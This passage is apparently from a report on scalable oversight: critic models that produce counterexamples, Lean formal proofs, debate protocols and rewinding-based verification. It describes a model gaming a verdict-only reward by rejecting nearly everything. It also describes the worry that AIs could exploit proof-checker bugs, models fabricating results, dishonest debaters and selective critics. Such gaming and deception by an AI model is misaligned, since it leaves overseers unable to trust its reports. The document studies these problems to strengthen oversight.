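Deng and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Arbiter, to judge programs and back up its judgments. Arbiter reads the problem and one program. It can write and run its own code, but it never sees the official tests or a correct solution. When it has finished, it submits:

- a verdict, which is either "accepted" or a type of failure, such as a wrong answer or running out of time
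- a diagnosis, which explains in words what is wrong
- a generator, which is a short program that prints one input meant to break the program

An automatic checker then runs the program on the official tests to see whether the verdict was right. It also runs the generator and checks that the resulting input obeys the problem's rules. If it does, the checker runs both the program and a correct solution on that input. The counterexample succeeds if the program crashes, exceeds its limits or gives a wrong answer.

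For example, in one USACO problem, a program must produce a list of numbers that meets certain minimums and maximums. A program that had passed every official test used zero to mean "no minimum", so it ignored any minimum that really was zero. Arbiter found this bug and produced a 14-character input in which the list has a single number with a minimum of 0. The program returned -1, meaning no such list exists, but a list containing only 0 works. Another accepted program ran out of time on an input in which 200,000 cows all play the same move in a version of rock, paper, scissors. Every game is a tie, so the right answer is zero, but the program needs 40 billion steps to compute it.

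During training, Arbiter earned most of its reward for inputs that really broke the program:

| Result on a faulty program | Reward |
|---|---|
| The verdict says that the program is faulty | 0.05 |
| The generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input obeys the problem's rules | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
| The verdict names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Arbiter received the full 1.00 just for accepting a correct program, because no single input could prove the program correct. The diagnosis received no credit because the checker cannot verify whether an explanation is true.

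Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for its verdict. About 85% of the training programs were faulty, so a model could earn a high reward by rejecting nearly all of them. The model's reward rose during training, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. As it learned to guess instead of testing, the average number of times it used its tools to run code or commands fell from 4.9 per program to below one.

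Training with the full reward raised the share of faulty programs that Arbiter broke from 40.61% to 62.67%. GPT-5.5 still broke a much larger share, but Deng and colleagues estimate that Arbiter's output costs about half a cent per program, compared with 29 cents for GPT-5.5 and $1.13 for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Does a working input mean the explanation is right?

Arbiter was not rewarded for its diagnoses, so they could have been wrong even when its inputs worked. To check them, Deng and colleagues asked three competitive programmers to read 400. The three agreed on every one, judging 332 correct, 65 incorrect and 3 too empty to be useful. Of the correct diagnoses, 169 were about sound programs. The other 163 identified a real bug, and 134 of those also pointed to the code responsible.

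When Arbiter proposed an input and the program could run, the input broke the program for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses but only 10.3% of the incorrect or empty ones. An input that breaks the program is therefore a good sign that the diagnosis is also correct.

A failed input is weaker evidence, because more than a quarter of the correct diagnoses also had a failed input. At these rates, if half of a critic's diagnoses are correct, one whose input fails still has about a 24% chance of being correct. An evaluator who dismissed every diagnosis without a working input would therefore dismiss many correct ones.

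The contrast between 71.6% and 10.3% also depends on how the programmers labelled the diagnoses. If Arbiter accused a program that had passed every official test, they counted the diagnosis as correct only if a working input confirmed it. Of the 65 incorrect diagnoses, 37 were unconfirmed accusations of this kind, so they lowered the second figure by definition. The published counts leave at most seven incorrect or empty diagnoses where Arbiter proposed an input for a program that was faulty and could run. Three or four of those seven seem to have come with a working input. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that a working input helps much more in telling true accusations from false ones than in telling good explanations of a real bug from bad ones. The three empty diagnoses, for example, only restated the counterexample.

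Xu and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked models both to repair faulty programs and to find inputs that made them fail. Gemini 3 Pro repaired 104 of 216 programs, including 42 for which it had not found a failing input. It may have recognized a familiar mistake, such as a subtraction that can give a negative remainder, and applied the standard fix without working out which inputs would trigger the error. It also found failing inputs for 37 programs that it did not repair. Some of this mismatch is luck, because the model had only one try at each task. Even so, fixing a flaw and triggering it are clearly different skills. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the diagnoses helped a model repair its own code more than the inputs did.

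### What contests provide that most work lacks

These success rates depend on an exact specification and a correct solution to compare against. Arbiter works without seeing a correct solution, but the checker that confirms its counterexamples needs one, along with a script that tests whether an input is allowed. Preparing all this takes effort even for contest problems. Deng and colleagues employed experienced competitive programmers to write input checks for all 39 USACO problems, plus special output checks for the six with more than one right answer. Shi and colleagues automated most of this work and needed human experts in fewer than 5% of cases. Checking whether an input is allowed can itself be difficult, for example when a problem's rules require every network in the input to have a route that visits each point exactly once.

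The AtCoder study shows what can go wrong without such checks. Xie and colleagues did not want to rely on the official judge, so they ran eight accepted programs and treated the output those programs agreed on as the right answer. In 125 of the apparent failures in one agent's results, this reference answer was wrong and the tested program was right. Nearly all of these cases came from a single problem. Across all five agents, the researchers also had to drop 1,094 programs because every input that broke them violated the problem's rules, which is more than the 906 faulty programs they ended up with.

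Most work that people ask AI systems to do has no accepted solutions. A request for new software rarely spells out every input the software must handle, and nobody has a correct version yet. Xie and colleagues say they have not yet extended their method to tasks that come with only a specification, or to tasks without accepted solutions.

A critic like Arbiter could still propose inputs for such work, but the evaluator would have to decide what the right output is. This is easy for a list with one number in it, or for 200,000 cows that always tie. Most of Arbiter's inputs are also short. Depending on the benchmark, 66% to 89% of those that obeyed the rules were under a kilobyte, roughly half a page of text, but 7% to 24% were at least a megabyte, which would fill hundreds of pages. If a program crashes on an input that size, the evaluator can see that something is wrong, but if it returns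 a number, they need another way to check it.

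## Can a flaw with no counterexample be made checkable in another way?

The earlier "proof" that n³ − n is always divisible by 6 checked only the numbers from 1 to 100, and no counterexample can expose this flaw. But if the evaluator asks the author model to write the proof in a form that a computer can check, they don't need a critic to explain what a proof is.

### Steps that a computer rejects

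A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Isabelle, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic from axioms, definitions and theorems it has already accepted. It also lists what still needs to be proved. If the author model submits its hundred cases, Lean will accept them and list the claim for every other number as unproved. An evaluator can then see that the proof is incomplete without knowing why a hundred cases are not enough.

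The flawed proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even, which wrote both numbers as 2k + 1, would fail in a similar way. In Lean, the assumption that a is odd gives a number k with a = 2k + 1, and the assumption that b is odd gives a separate number m with b = 2m + 1. Lean rejects a proof that uses k for both at the line claiming that b = 2k + 1, because nothing before that line implies it. If the proof uses m for b, the sum is 2(k + m + 1) and Lean accepts the proof.

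If the author model has to supply a formal proof, the evaluator can treat the theorem as unproved until it does, without waiting for a critic to find a counterexample. A rejected proof is weaker evidence of a flaw than a counterexample, though, because Lean also rejects a step that is correct but leaves out a detail. Someone who understands the subject may still have to look at the rejected line and decide whether the step is wrong or only incomplete.

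Formal proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Running the check can now be an obstacle too. Kevin Buzzard tried to check those 13 million lines, but his computer quickly ran out of memory (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

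A formal proof must also follow the written argument to reveal a gap in it. An AI system translating a proof into Lean may find a way around a gap. The theorem is then certainly true, but the written proof is still wrong. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen studied a result OpenAI announced about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one.

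### Checking the statement itself

As with the Jacobian conjecture, a person still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Buzzard gives the example of a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

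Anyone who tried to prove the statement would notice that mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author model accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Anyone who knows Lean can spot such errors in one line, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The proof uses an AI-generated library in which about 5,600 lines of definitions determine the theorem's meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that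 Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, since a careless definition would often have made the statement false, but the proof would not rule out a definition that made the theorem too easy.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. An evaluator who knew only that the paper "came with a Lean proof" would misunderstand what the computer had checked.

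### How volunteers checked the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had vetted its formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, before Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

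The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, using four criteria that Buzzard had published the week before. The statement had to be right, the code had to compile, it had to prove that exact statement, and the proof had to be valid. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines and got the same result. Since a library that large could contain an altered definition that makes the theorem trivial, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the statement. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement.

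The last criterion raises the question of whether to trust the checking software. Lean relies on a small program called the *kernel*, which must approve every proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and found several in the kernel and in other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI system asked for a proof might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an AI system attempt this unprompted, but he built a new checker, con-leche, to rule it out. It comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Con-leche, the kernel and several checkers in different programming languages all accepted Alpöge's proof.

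Anyone with enough computing power can repeat these checks. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own and published the scripts. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems.

### How much of the proof people could follow

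Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when they could follow only its outline. On the day it was released, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people understood them, and put this proof last (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The first result had a readable paper and the second had a rough one, but this proof had only Lean code.

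The outline of the proof emerged quickly. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, the argument consists of one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn it into the theorem. The estimate gives an upper bound on certain sums over the prime numbers that holds on long stretches of numbers, however far out one looks. If a zero of the zeta function lay off the critical line, the sums would exceed that bound on at least one of those stretches. Number theorists know this kind of reasoning well, but the proof of the estimate combines several of the most technical theories in modern number theory.

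With help from three AI systems, Rubinstein wrote a guide that had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate, but reduces the estimate to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that still leaves a central arithmetic bound unproved.

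The people explaining the formal proof still had to leave gaps in the hardest part, even though the proof itself had none. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Proofs that people have to read

Without a formal proof, checking depends on experts reading. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI. Torres recounts that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its release, several people had reported problems that AI models helped them find. Each report is an explanatory critique, so somebody has to compare it with the draft to see whether it is right.

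The First Proof test of February 2026 showed that specialists reading even a short proof can be unsure whether it is correct. A group of mathematicians published ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet made public. AI systems replied with proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so specialists had to read them. OpenAI at first thought its model's answer to the second question was probably right, but changed its mind after seeing the organizers' comments and other people's analysis. Experts assessing Google DeepMind's answers disagreed about one of them. If the proofs had been formal, a computer could have checked them, and the experts would have had to judge only whether each formal statement matched the original question.

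Checking Alpöge's proof by reading it would have been hopeless. Landymore reports that a written version runs to about 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke.

### Narrowing a dispute to one entry

Much AI work cannot be written in Lean, because judging it depends on what words mean or what people want. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to judge such work. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who wins. The author model can defend its work, the critic can attack it, and the evaluator can judge. The hope is that the two models can reduce a long argument to one small disagreement that the evaluator can settle.

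Suppose an author model has to add 14, 9, 23, 6, 17, 11, 8 and 20. The correct total is 108, but the model claims 118. In each round, it must split its claim into two smaller ones, and the critic picks one to dispute.

| Author model's claim | How the model splits it | What the critic disputes |
|---|---|---|
| All eight numbers add up to 118 | The first four make 52 and the last four make 66 | The last four |
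| The last four add up to 66 | 17 and 11 make 28, and the last two make 38 | The last two |
| The last two add up to 38 | The seventh number is 18 and the eighth is 20 | The seventh |

The evaluator sees in the list that the seventh number is 8 and rejects the total. They must also check in each round that the parts add up to the whole, for instance that 52 + 66 = 118. If the parts add up but the whole is wrong, at least one part must be wrong, so an honest critic always has something to dispute. If the total had been right, the author model could have given correct parts every time, and the critic would have ended up disputing a correct entry.

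Each round halves the list, so a million numbers would take 20 rounds. The evaluator would add 20 pairs of numbers and look up one entry, instead of adding up a million.

The judge can do even less if the author model writes out all its intermediate results at the start. The critic points to one result that does not follow from the two it was computed from. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits, or yes-or-no symbols, the judge has to read. If a computation has s elementary steps, each combining two bits, the critic needs log₂ s bits to name a step. The judge reads those bits, the disputed result and the two bits it came from, which makes log₂ s + 3 bits in total. For a billion steps, that is about 33 bits.

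### What a judge can settle in theory

In the original theory of debate, Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle every question in *PSPACE*, including some very hard ones. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. It contains NP and co-NP, the classes in the earlier comparison between finding and checking.

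A board game helps explain why. Proving that the first player can force a win might require examining every possible reply to every move, and then every reply to those. But if two perfect players play the game, a spectator only needs to see who wins. In a debate, each claim or challenge is a move, and the honest side always has a response that leads to a win.

The judge in the original theory might still have to read the entire debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that for a PSPACE question n bits long, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n. Their proof treats the judge's work as another long computation. The author model writes out every step a careful judge would take, the critic points to one, and the real judge checks only that step. Strictly, the result covers a slightly larger class called PSPACE/poly, which also allows a fixed set of hints for each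 size of question.

The judge cannot do much better. After reading a bit, the judge can look in one of two places next, depending on the bit's value. With q readings, there are at most about 2^q places the judge could ever look. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must be able to reach each of them, so q must be at least about log₂ n.

These results measure only how much the judge reads. The debate itself may be enormously long, and the debaters must be able to find the best argument no matter how much computation that takes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxes the second requirement so that the honest model needs only a reasonable amount of computing power, even if the dishonest model has no such limit.

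They also allow for steps that only people can judge, such as those in a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Experts cannot read every contract that a model drafts during training. Under suitable assumptions, they would need to judge only a fixed number of passages, however long the contract is. This requires the models to set out reasoning that careful people could have checked in full if they had the time. After training, nobody judges the passages, and the user accepts what one model produces unless the other points out a flaw. The method therefore depends heavily on the second model's ability to find flaws.

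### When the critic cannot say where the mistake is

In the example with eight numbers, the critic could tell which half was wrong by adding it up. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*. These have many steps, and at least one is false, but neither debater can tell which. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lists the problem among the known limitations of debate.

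Factoring shows how it can happen. Take a 600-digit number N that is the product of two large primes, neither known to the debaters. The author model claims that no number from 2 up to the square root of N divides it. This is false, because the smaller prime does. The model splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. The critic has to dispute the half that does, then whichever half of that range contains the divisor, and so on for about a thousand rounds, until the evaluator can settle the matter with a single division. But always choosing the right half would amount to finding the prime, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer do that in a practical amount of time for numbers this large. A critic who guessed would almost certainly dispute a true claim at some point and lose.

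An all-powerful critic would find the prime at once, so the PSPACE result still holds. The real critic knows the claim is false because a quick test can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors. In this case, the critic could show the evaluator the test instead of debating ranges. For many false arguments, no such alternative is known, and an honest critic can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic could say the same about any long, correct argument. An evaluator who believes such complaints will reject sound work, but if the evaluator dismisses them, an author model can get false work accepted by making the argument confusing enough.

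In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* as a partial solution. The author model, called the prover, still breaks its argument into smaller claims. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to say which one is false. The prover can challenge an estimate as too high or too low.

Suppose the prover splits the range of possible divisors into a thousand parts, and the estimator gives each part a 99.9% chance of containing none. By these estimates, about one part should contain a divisor, so the estimator does not accept the prover's conclusion. To win, the prover has to show that particular estimates are wrong, which it can't do without some information about where a divisor is. The prover has no more of this information than the estimator does, so the confusing argument no longer gives it an advantage.

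The protocol can also make a correct argument look doubtful. If an honest argument needs all of its thousand steps to hold, and the estimator gives each an independent 99.9% chance, the chance that they all hold is only about 37%. The guarantee therefore covers only arguments whose conclusions still hold under small changes in these probabilities. An honest author model may have to find a sturdier argument, such as one that supports its conclusion in several ways, and such an argument may not exist.

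### Proving that a computation ran as stated

Sometimes the doubt is about what a computer actually did. An author model might make up a number and report it as the result of a week-long simulation, like the person who sent curl the output of a debugging session that never happened. The evaluator could expose this by running the simulation, but that would take a week. Cryptographers have developed proofs that let a checker confirm such a result much faster.

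A computer's record of its work might have a single false entry among millions, which a random check would almost certainly miss. The prover therefore has to encode the record so that one error changes most of the encoded version. One common method uses polynomials. Exactly one polynomial of degree below 1,000 passes through any 1,000 given values, so the prover can extend a record of 1,000 numbers to 4,000 by evaluating the polynomial at 3,000 more points. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than 999 points, so if two records differ in even one number, their extended versions differ in at least 3,001 of their 4,000 places.

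The prover also turns the rules of the computation into equations between polynomials, so that a single broken rule makes the equations fail in most places. If they fail in three quarters of places, a checker who tests 20 at random has less than one chance in a trillion of missing the problem. Testing the Jacobian determinant at random points works on the same principle.

The prover first sends a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the whole extended record, so that it cannot change the record after learning which places the checker will test. When it later reveals an entry, it also sends a short proof that the entry belongs to the record with that hash. Many systems also use the hash to choose the random places, so the prover can send everything in one message. Blockchains already use such proofs.

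Guan and colleagues avoid cryptography by using the control that the evaluator often has over the machine that runs the AI model. In their method, called *rewinding*, the checker saves a copy of the model's state just after the model has worked out its record. The checker asks about one entry, restores the saved copy, and asks about another. The restored model has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first. The method fails if the model can store notes somewhere the checker does not restore.

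One reason to avoid cryptography is that it relies on unproven assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and AI is putting them under closer scrutiny. Guan and colleagues cite recent AI-discovered results against the exponential time hypothesis. They also cite a faster algorithm for a problem that underlies much of today's encryption, which works only if those results are correct. Rewinding needs no such assumptions and works even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

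Their method can also handle computations that repeatedly consult something whose inner workings the checker cannot see, such as a database or a person's judgment. The checker repeats a random sample of the queries and compares the answers with the ones the prover used. A sample would usually miss a single false answer, so the method covers only computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the answers change.

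Guan and colleagues tested this on computations that consulted a small handwritten-digit recognition program between 256 and about 67 million times. The checker typically needed to consult the program only about 76 times, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. But the checker also has other work to do, so checking was faster than rerunning the computation only when there were more than about seven million consultations. On the largest computation, checking took an eighth as long as rerunning it.

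Those times leave out a preparatory step in which the checker reads a full description of the computation. That step is worth doing if the checker will check the same computation on many inputs, but may not be for a single result. In a second experiment, on a computation that did not consult anything, Guan and colleagues adapted an advanced cryptographic proof system to use rewinding. The prover produced its proof about twice as fast as with the original system.

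The evaluator cannot use any of these methods to check whether the author model ran the right computation. A cryptographic proof would confirm that the program meant to find the largest product of two numbers returns 2 for the list -10, -9, 1, 2, even though the correct answer is 90. In the digit experiment, the small program guesses each digit from only six pixels. If it misreads a 7 as a 1 and the prover reports that output accurately, the checker will find nothing wrong.

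## What does an evaluator miss by accepting evidence without understanding it?

A witness can be enough to reject a piece of work. Someone who receives a program that fails can send it back without knowing why it fails. But usually somebody has to repair the program, and the evaluator has to decide how far to trust the author model's next one. Knowing what went wrong helps a great deal with both.

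### Repairing a program

Deng and colleagues tested whether an explanation or a failing input helps more in repairing a program. Two AI models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B, served as solvers, revising programs for 30 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, which scores programs from 0 to 100. For each problem, they began with eight programs and could revise each up to eight times. Arbiter, the model trained to back its verdicts with inputs, reviewed every version. The solver saw Arbiter's verdict with its written diagnosis, the code that generates its failing input, or both. In two other conditions, the solver saw either only its previous code or the official verdict and score.

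The table gives the average of the best scores that each solver reached in up to eight submissions.

| What the solver saw | Qwen: easy | Qwen: medium | Qwen: hard | GPT-OSS: easy | GPT-OSS: medium | GPT-OSS: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous code only | 93.6 | 59.8 | 16.6 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 28.5 |
| Official verdict and score | 98.1 | 64.7 | 17.4 | 94.3 | 86.0 | 35.5 |
| Arbiter's verdict and input generator | 92.5 | 65.9 | 13.4 | 96.8 | 84.1 | 35.8 |
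| Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 100.0 | 69.0 | 20.1 | 95.4 | 89.2 | 39.1 |
| All three from Arbiter | 95.8 | 67.7 | 19.3 | 96.0 | 88.6 | 38.3 |

On the hardest problems, Qwen averaged 20.1 points with the diagnosis and 13.4 with the input generator. The diagnosis did better in five of the six columns here, and in ten of twelve comparisons when results with a single submission are included. Both exceptions came from GPT-OSS-120B on the easiest problems. Adding the generator to the diagnosis did not consistently improve scores.

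The diagnosis also beat the official verdict and score in every column, even though Arbiter makes more mistakes than the official judge. For repair, a usually correct explanation of the flaw helped more than near certainty that a flaw existed. More than half of the correct diagnoses that identified a bug also included a way to fix it. In one case, the program updated a record before reading the old value it needed, and the suggested fix was to read the value first.

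Many diagnoses quote a failing input themselves, so the comparison does not cleanly separate explanation from evidence. One diagnosis includes a short list of costs, a time budget, the program's answer of three wins, and the right answer of two. The generator's code does not include the right answer, so some of the diagnosis's advantage may come from containing better evidence. Missing inputs probably explain little of the gap. Arbiter supplied no generator when it accepted a program, but the published rates imply that about nine in ten of its rejections came with one.

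The solvers were also AI models, and a person might use the two kinds of help differently. Someone who cannot follow a diagnosis can still pass it to the author model and ask for a repair. They must then judge the repaired program, and rerunning the witness shows only that this one failure is gone.

### Repairs that only remove the evidence

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems found and repaired vulnerabilities in open-source software. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, also tested two simpler agents. Of one agent's 53 repairs, 20 passed every automatic check but contained errors that only manual review caught, as did 26 of the other's 57. For the most accurate contest entries, the share of such repairs was between 16% and 21%. Some of the faulty repairs stopped the crash but changed what the program does in ways that no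 test covered.

*PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing vulnerabilities, tests for such changes by also running the repaired program on harmless inputs. One of its checks examines the program's final state. Without that check, the agents' success rates would have been 4.7 to 11.3 percentage points higher.

Ordinary bug fixes have the same problem, which Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) call test overfitting in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*. SWE-bench is a collection of real problems reported to open-source projects, and it counts a repair as correct if it passes the project's tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) introduced stronger tests, and about one in five repairs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. Of 100 such repairs that the researchers read, 47 contained logic errors and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

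One of these problems came from Django, a framework for building websites. Django passes a database password to another program and has to convert it to text first. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so it accepted 25 wrong repairs that left out the conversion. Someone who understood the flaw would have known to try a password of another type, while someone who knew only that the test used to fail and now passes would have had no reason to.

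The figure of one in five may be too high, because stronger tests can check for behaviour that nobody asked for. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 55 repairs labelled as wrong, nearly all because they failed a SWE-ABS test. The original problem report clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases, did not require it in 32, and was unclear in 14. Projects' own tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, programmers write these tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different repair that works just as well.

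A test suite can be too strict and too lenient at once. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes a suite that an AI model wrote for a problem in the web server Caddy. The suite accepted about a third of the wrong repairs and rejected about half of the correct ones. Comparing a repair with the developers' own doesn't always show whether it is correct either. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), only 28.6% of the repairs that passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' version were certainly wrong.

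METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides the best evidence that passing repairs are often inadequate. It estimates that project maintainers would reject about half of them, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Four experienced developers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for the study, and The Decoder reports that many of their objections were to code that did not work properly rather than to its style. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to comments, so newer agents that can may do better.

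### What an explanation added to the Jacobian counterexample

An evaluator can confirm Levent Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by computing a determinant and checking that three points give the same output. Those checks leave an astonishing coincidence unexplained. Terence Tao pointed out on his blog What's new that the determinant of such a map could have more than a thousand nonconstant terms, yet here all of them vanish.

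Tao explained much of this coincidence by building the map out of multiplication. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. For example, s − t/2 times st + t²/2 is s²t − t³/4. But you cannot tell from this cubic which pair produced it, because any of its three linear factors, t, s − t/2 and s + t/2, could have been the linear polynomial, with the other two multiplied to make the quadratic.

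Each input (x, y, z) of Alpöge's map stands for one such pair, in which the linear polynomial is xs + (1 + xy)t. The map multiplies the pair and returns three coefficients of the cubic, two of them doubled. The fourth coefficient, that of s²t, is always 1. Under Tao's formulas, the three points that the map sends to the same place become three ways of splitting one cubic:

| Point | Linear polynomial | Quadratic polynomial |
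|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | st + t²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 |

Each pair multiplies to s²t − t³/4, so the map returns (−1/4, 0, 0) every time.

The factors also explain why the map is reversible close to any point. Tao allows only pairs in which the linear polynomial is not a factor of the quadratic. He also fixes their scale, since doubling one polynomial and halving the other would leave the product unchanged. If a pair changes slightly, the cubic's factors also change slightly, so the factor nearest the old linear polynomial must be the new linear polynomial. Someone who knows the pair approximately can therefore recover it exactly from the cubic, while someone who has only the cubic is left with three possibilities.

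It remains puzzling why one step works. A pair has five coefficients, and Tao's restrictions leave three free. To contradict the conjecture, the remaining pairs must match the points of ordinary three-dimensional space exactly, with polynomials that convert each into the other. There are three essentially different ways to choose the last restriction, and only one works. Tao proved by calculation that it does, but wrote that he did "not have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this miracle".

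Van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the problem since 1985, asked in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* how a person could have found the example without AI. The search started from the third output of Alpöge's map, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). No output of a reversible polynomial map can factor in this way, so this factorization alone shows that the map is not reversible. Van den Essen took a similar polynomial as one output, repeatedly made the simplest choice for the others, and arrived at essentially the same map. But the search was much easier because van den Essen already knew that a counterexample existed and what part of it looked like.

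Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen showed in *Jacobian Conjecture* that a few simple conditions determine which terms appear in the map. They regard the numbers in front of those terms as still unexplained.

Explanations also helped mathematicians construct and understand further counterexamples. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) develops David Speyer's picture, which uses the tangent lines of a curve. In the case of a parabola, each input specifies a tangent and a position along it, and the output is the point at that position. A point outside the parabola lies on two tangents, so two inputs give the same output. Alpöge's map uses a cubic curve, for which a typical point lies on three tangents. Suitable curves of higher degree give maps that send even more inputs to the same output.

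Another mathematician, Gallagher, had published an infinite family of such counterexamples the day after Alpöge's announcement. Gao extended the tangent picture to higher dimensions, with help from Claude Fable 5 on the proofs. Some of the resulting maps are of a new kind, because they are not three-dimensional counterexamples with extra coordinates added.

An evaluator who had only done the arithmetic would have been just as justified in rejecting the conjecture, but would not have known how to construct a map with four coinciding points. They could still have learned later. The explanations appeared within days because the counterexample gave mathematicians something definite to explain.

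### Flaws that the critic chooses to show

An evaluator who confirms all of a critic's evidence still sees only the flaws the critic chose to demonstrate. Suppose an evaluator must choose between two payroll programs. The critic supplies five inputs that crash the first program and none that expose a flaw in the second. All five crashes are real, but they happen only when someone enters a date in the year 9999, while the second program underpays everyone who works past midnight. The critic may have missed the underpayment or found it and not reported it, and the evaluator can't tell which from the five crashes.

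Even an honest critic will miss some flaws. Suppose half the programs in a batch are faulty and the critic breaks 81.51% of the faulty ones, as GPT-5.5 did in Deng and colleagues' tests. About 16% of the programs that survive will be faulty, even if the critic tries equally hard on every program and reports everything it finds.

Relying on demonstrations also affects which flaws people repair. *SoK* discusses nine cases in which contest entries failed to repair a vulnerability, although most entries had comparable repair agents. One likely reason is that the entry never produced an input that demonstrated the flaw, so it never began a repair. The number of such inputs also doesn't show how serious the flaws are, as curl's developers learned from accurate reports of bugs that were not vulnerabilities.

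A critic that writes explanations can be just as selective, but an evaluator who understands the program can check the parts the critic did not mention. An evaluator who does not understand it can at least avoid relying only on the critic's tests. They could compare the program's results with what people were owed on a few hundred randomly chosen past payslips, or ask a second critic to look for flaws in the program that the first one did not criticize.

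### Knowing that and knowing why

Philosophers have long argued about whether proof without explanation leaves something out. In the *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing why. Suppose you reason that whatever does not twinkle is near, and the planets do not twinkle, so they are near. This shows that the planets are near but does not explain why, since they do not twinkle because they are near. Like the lack of twinkling, a failing test is a symptom from which you can infer the flaw.

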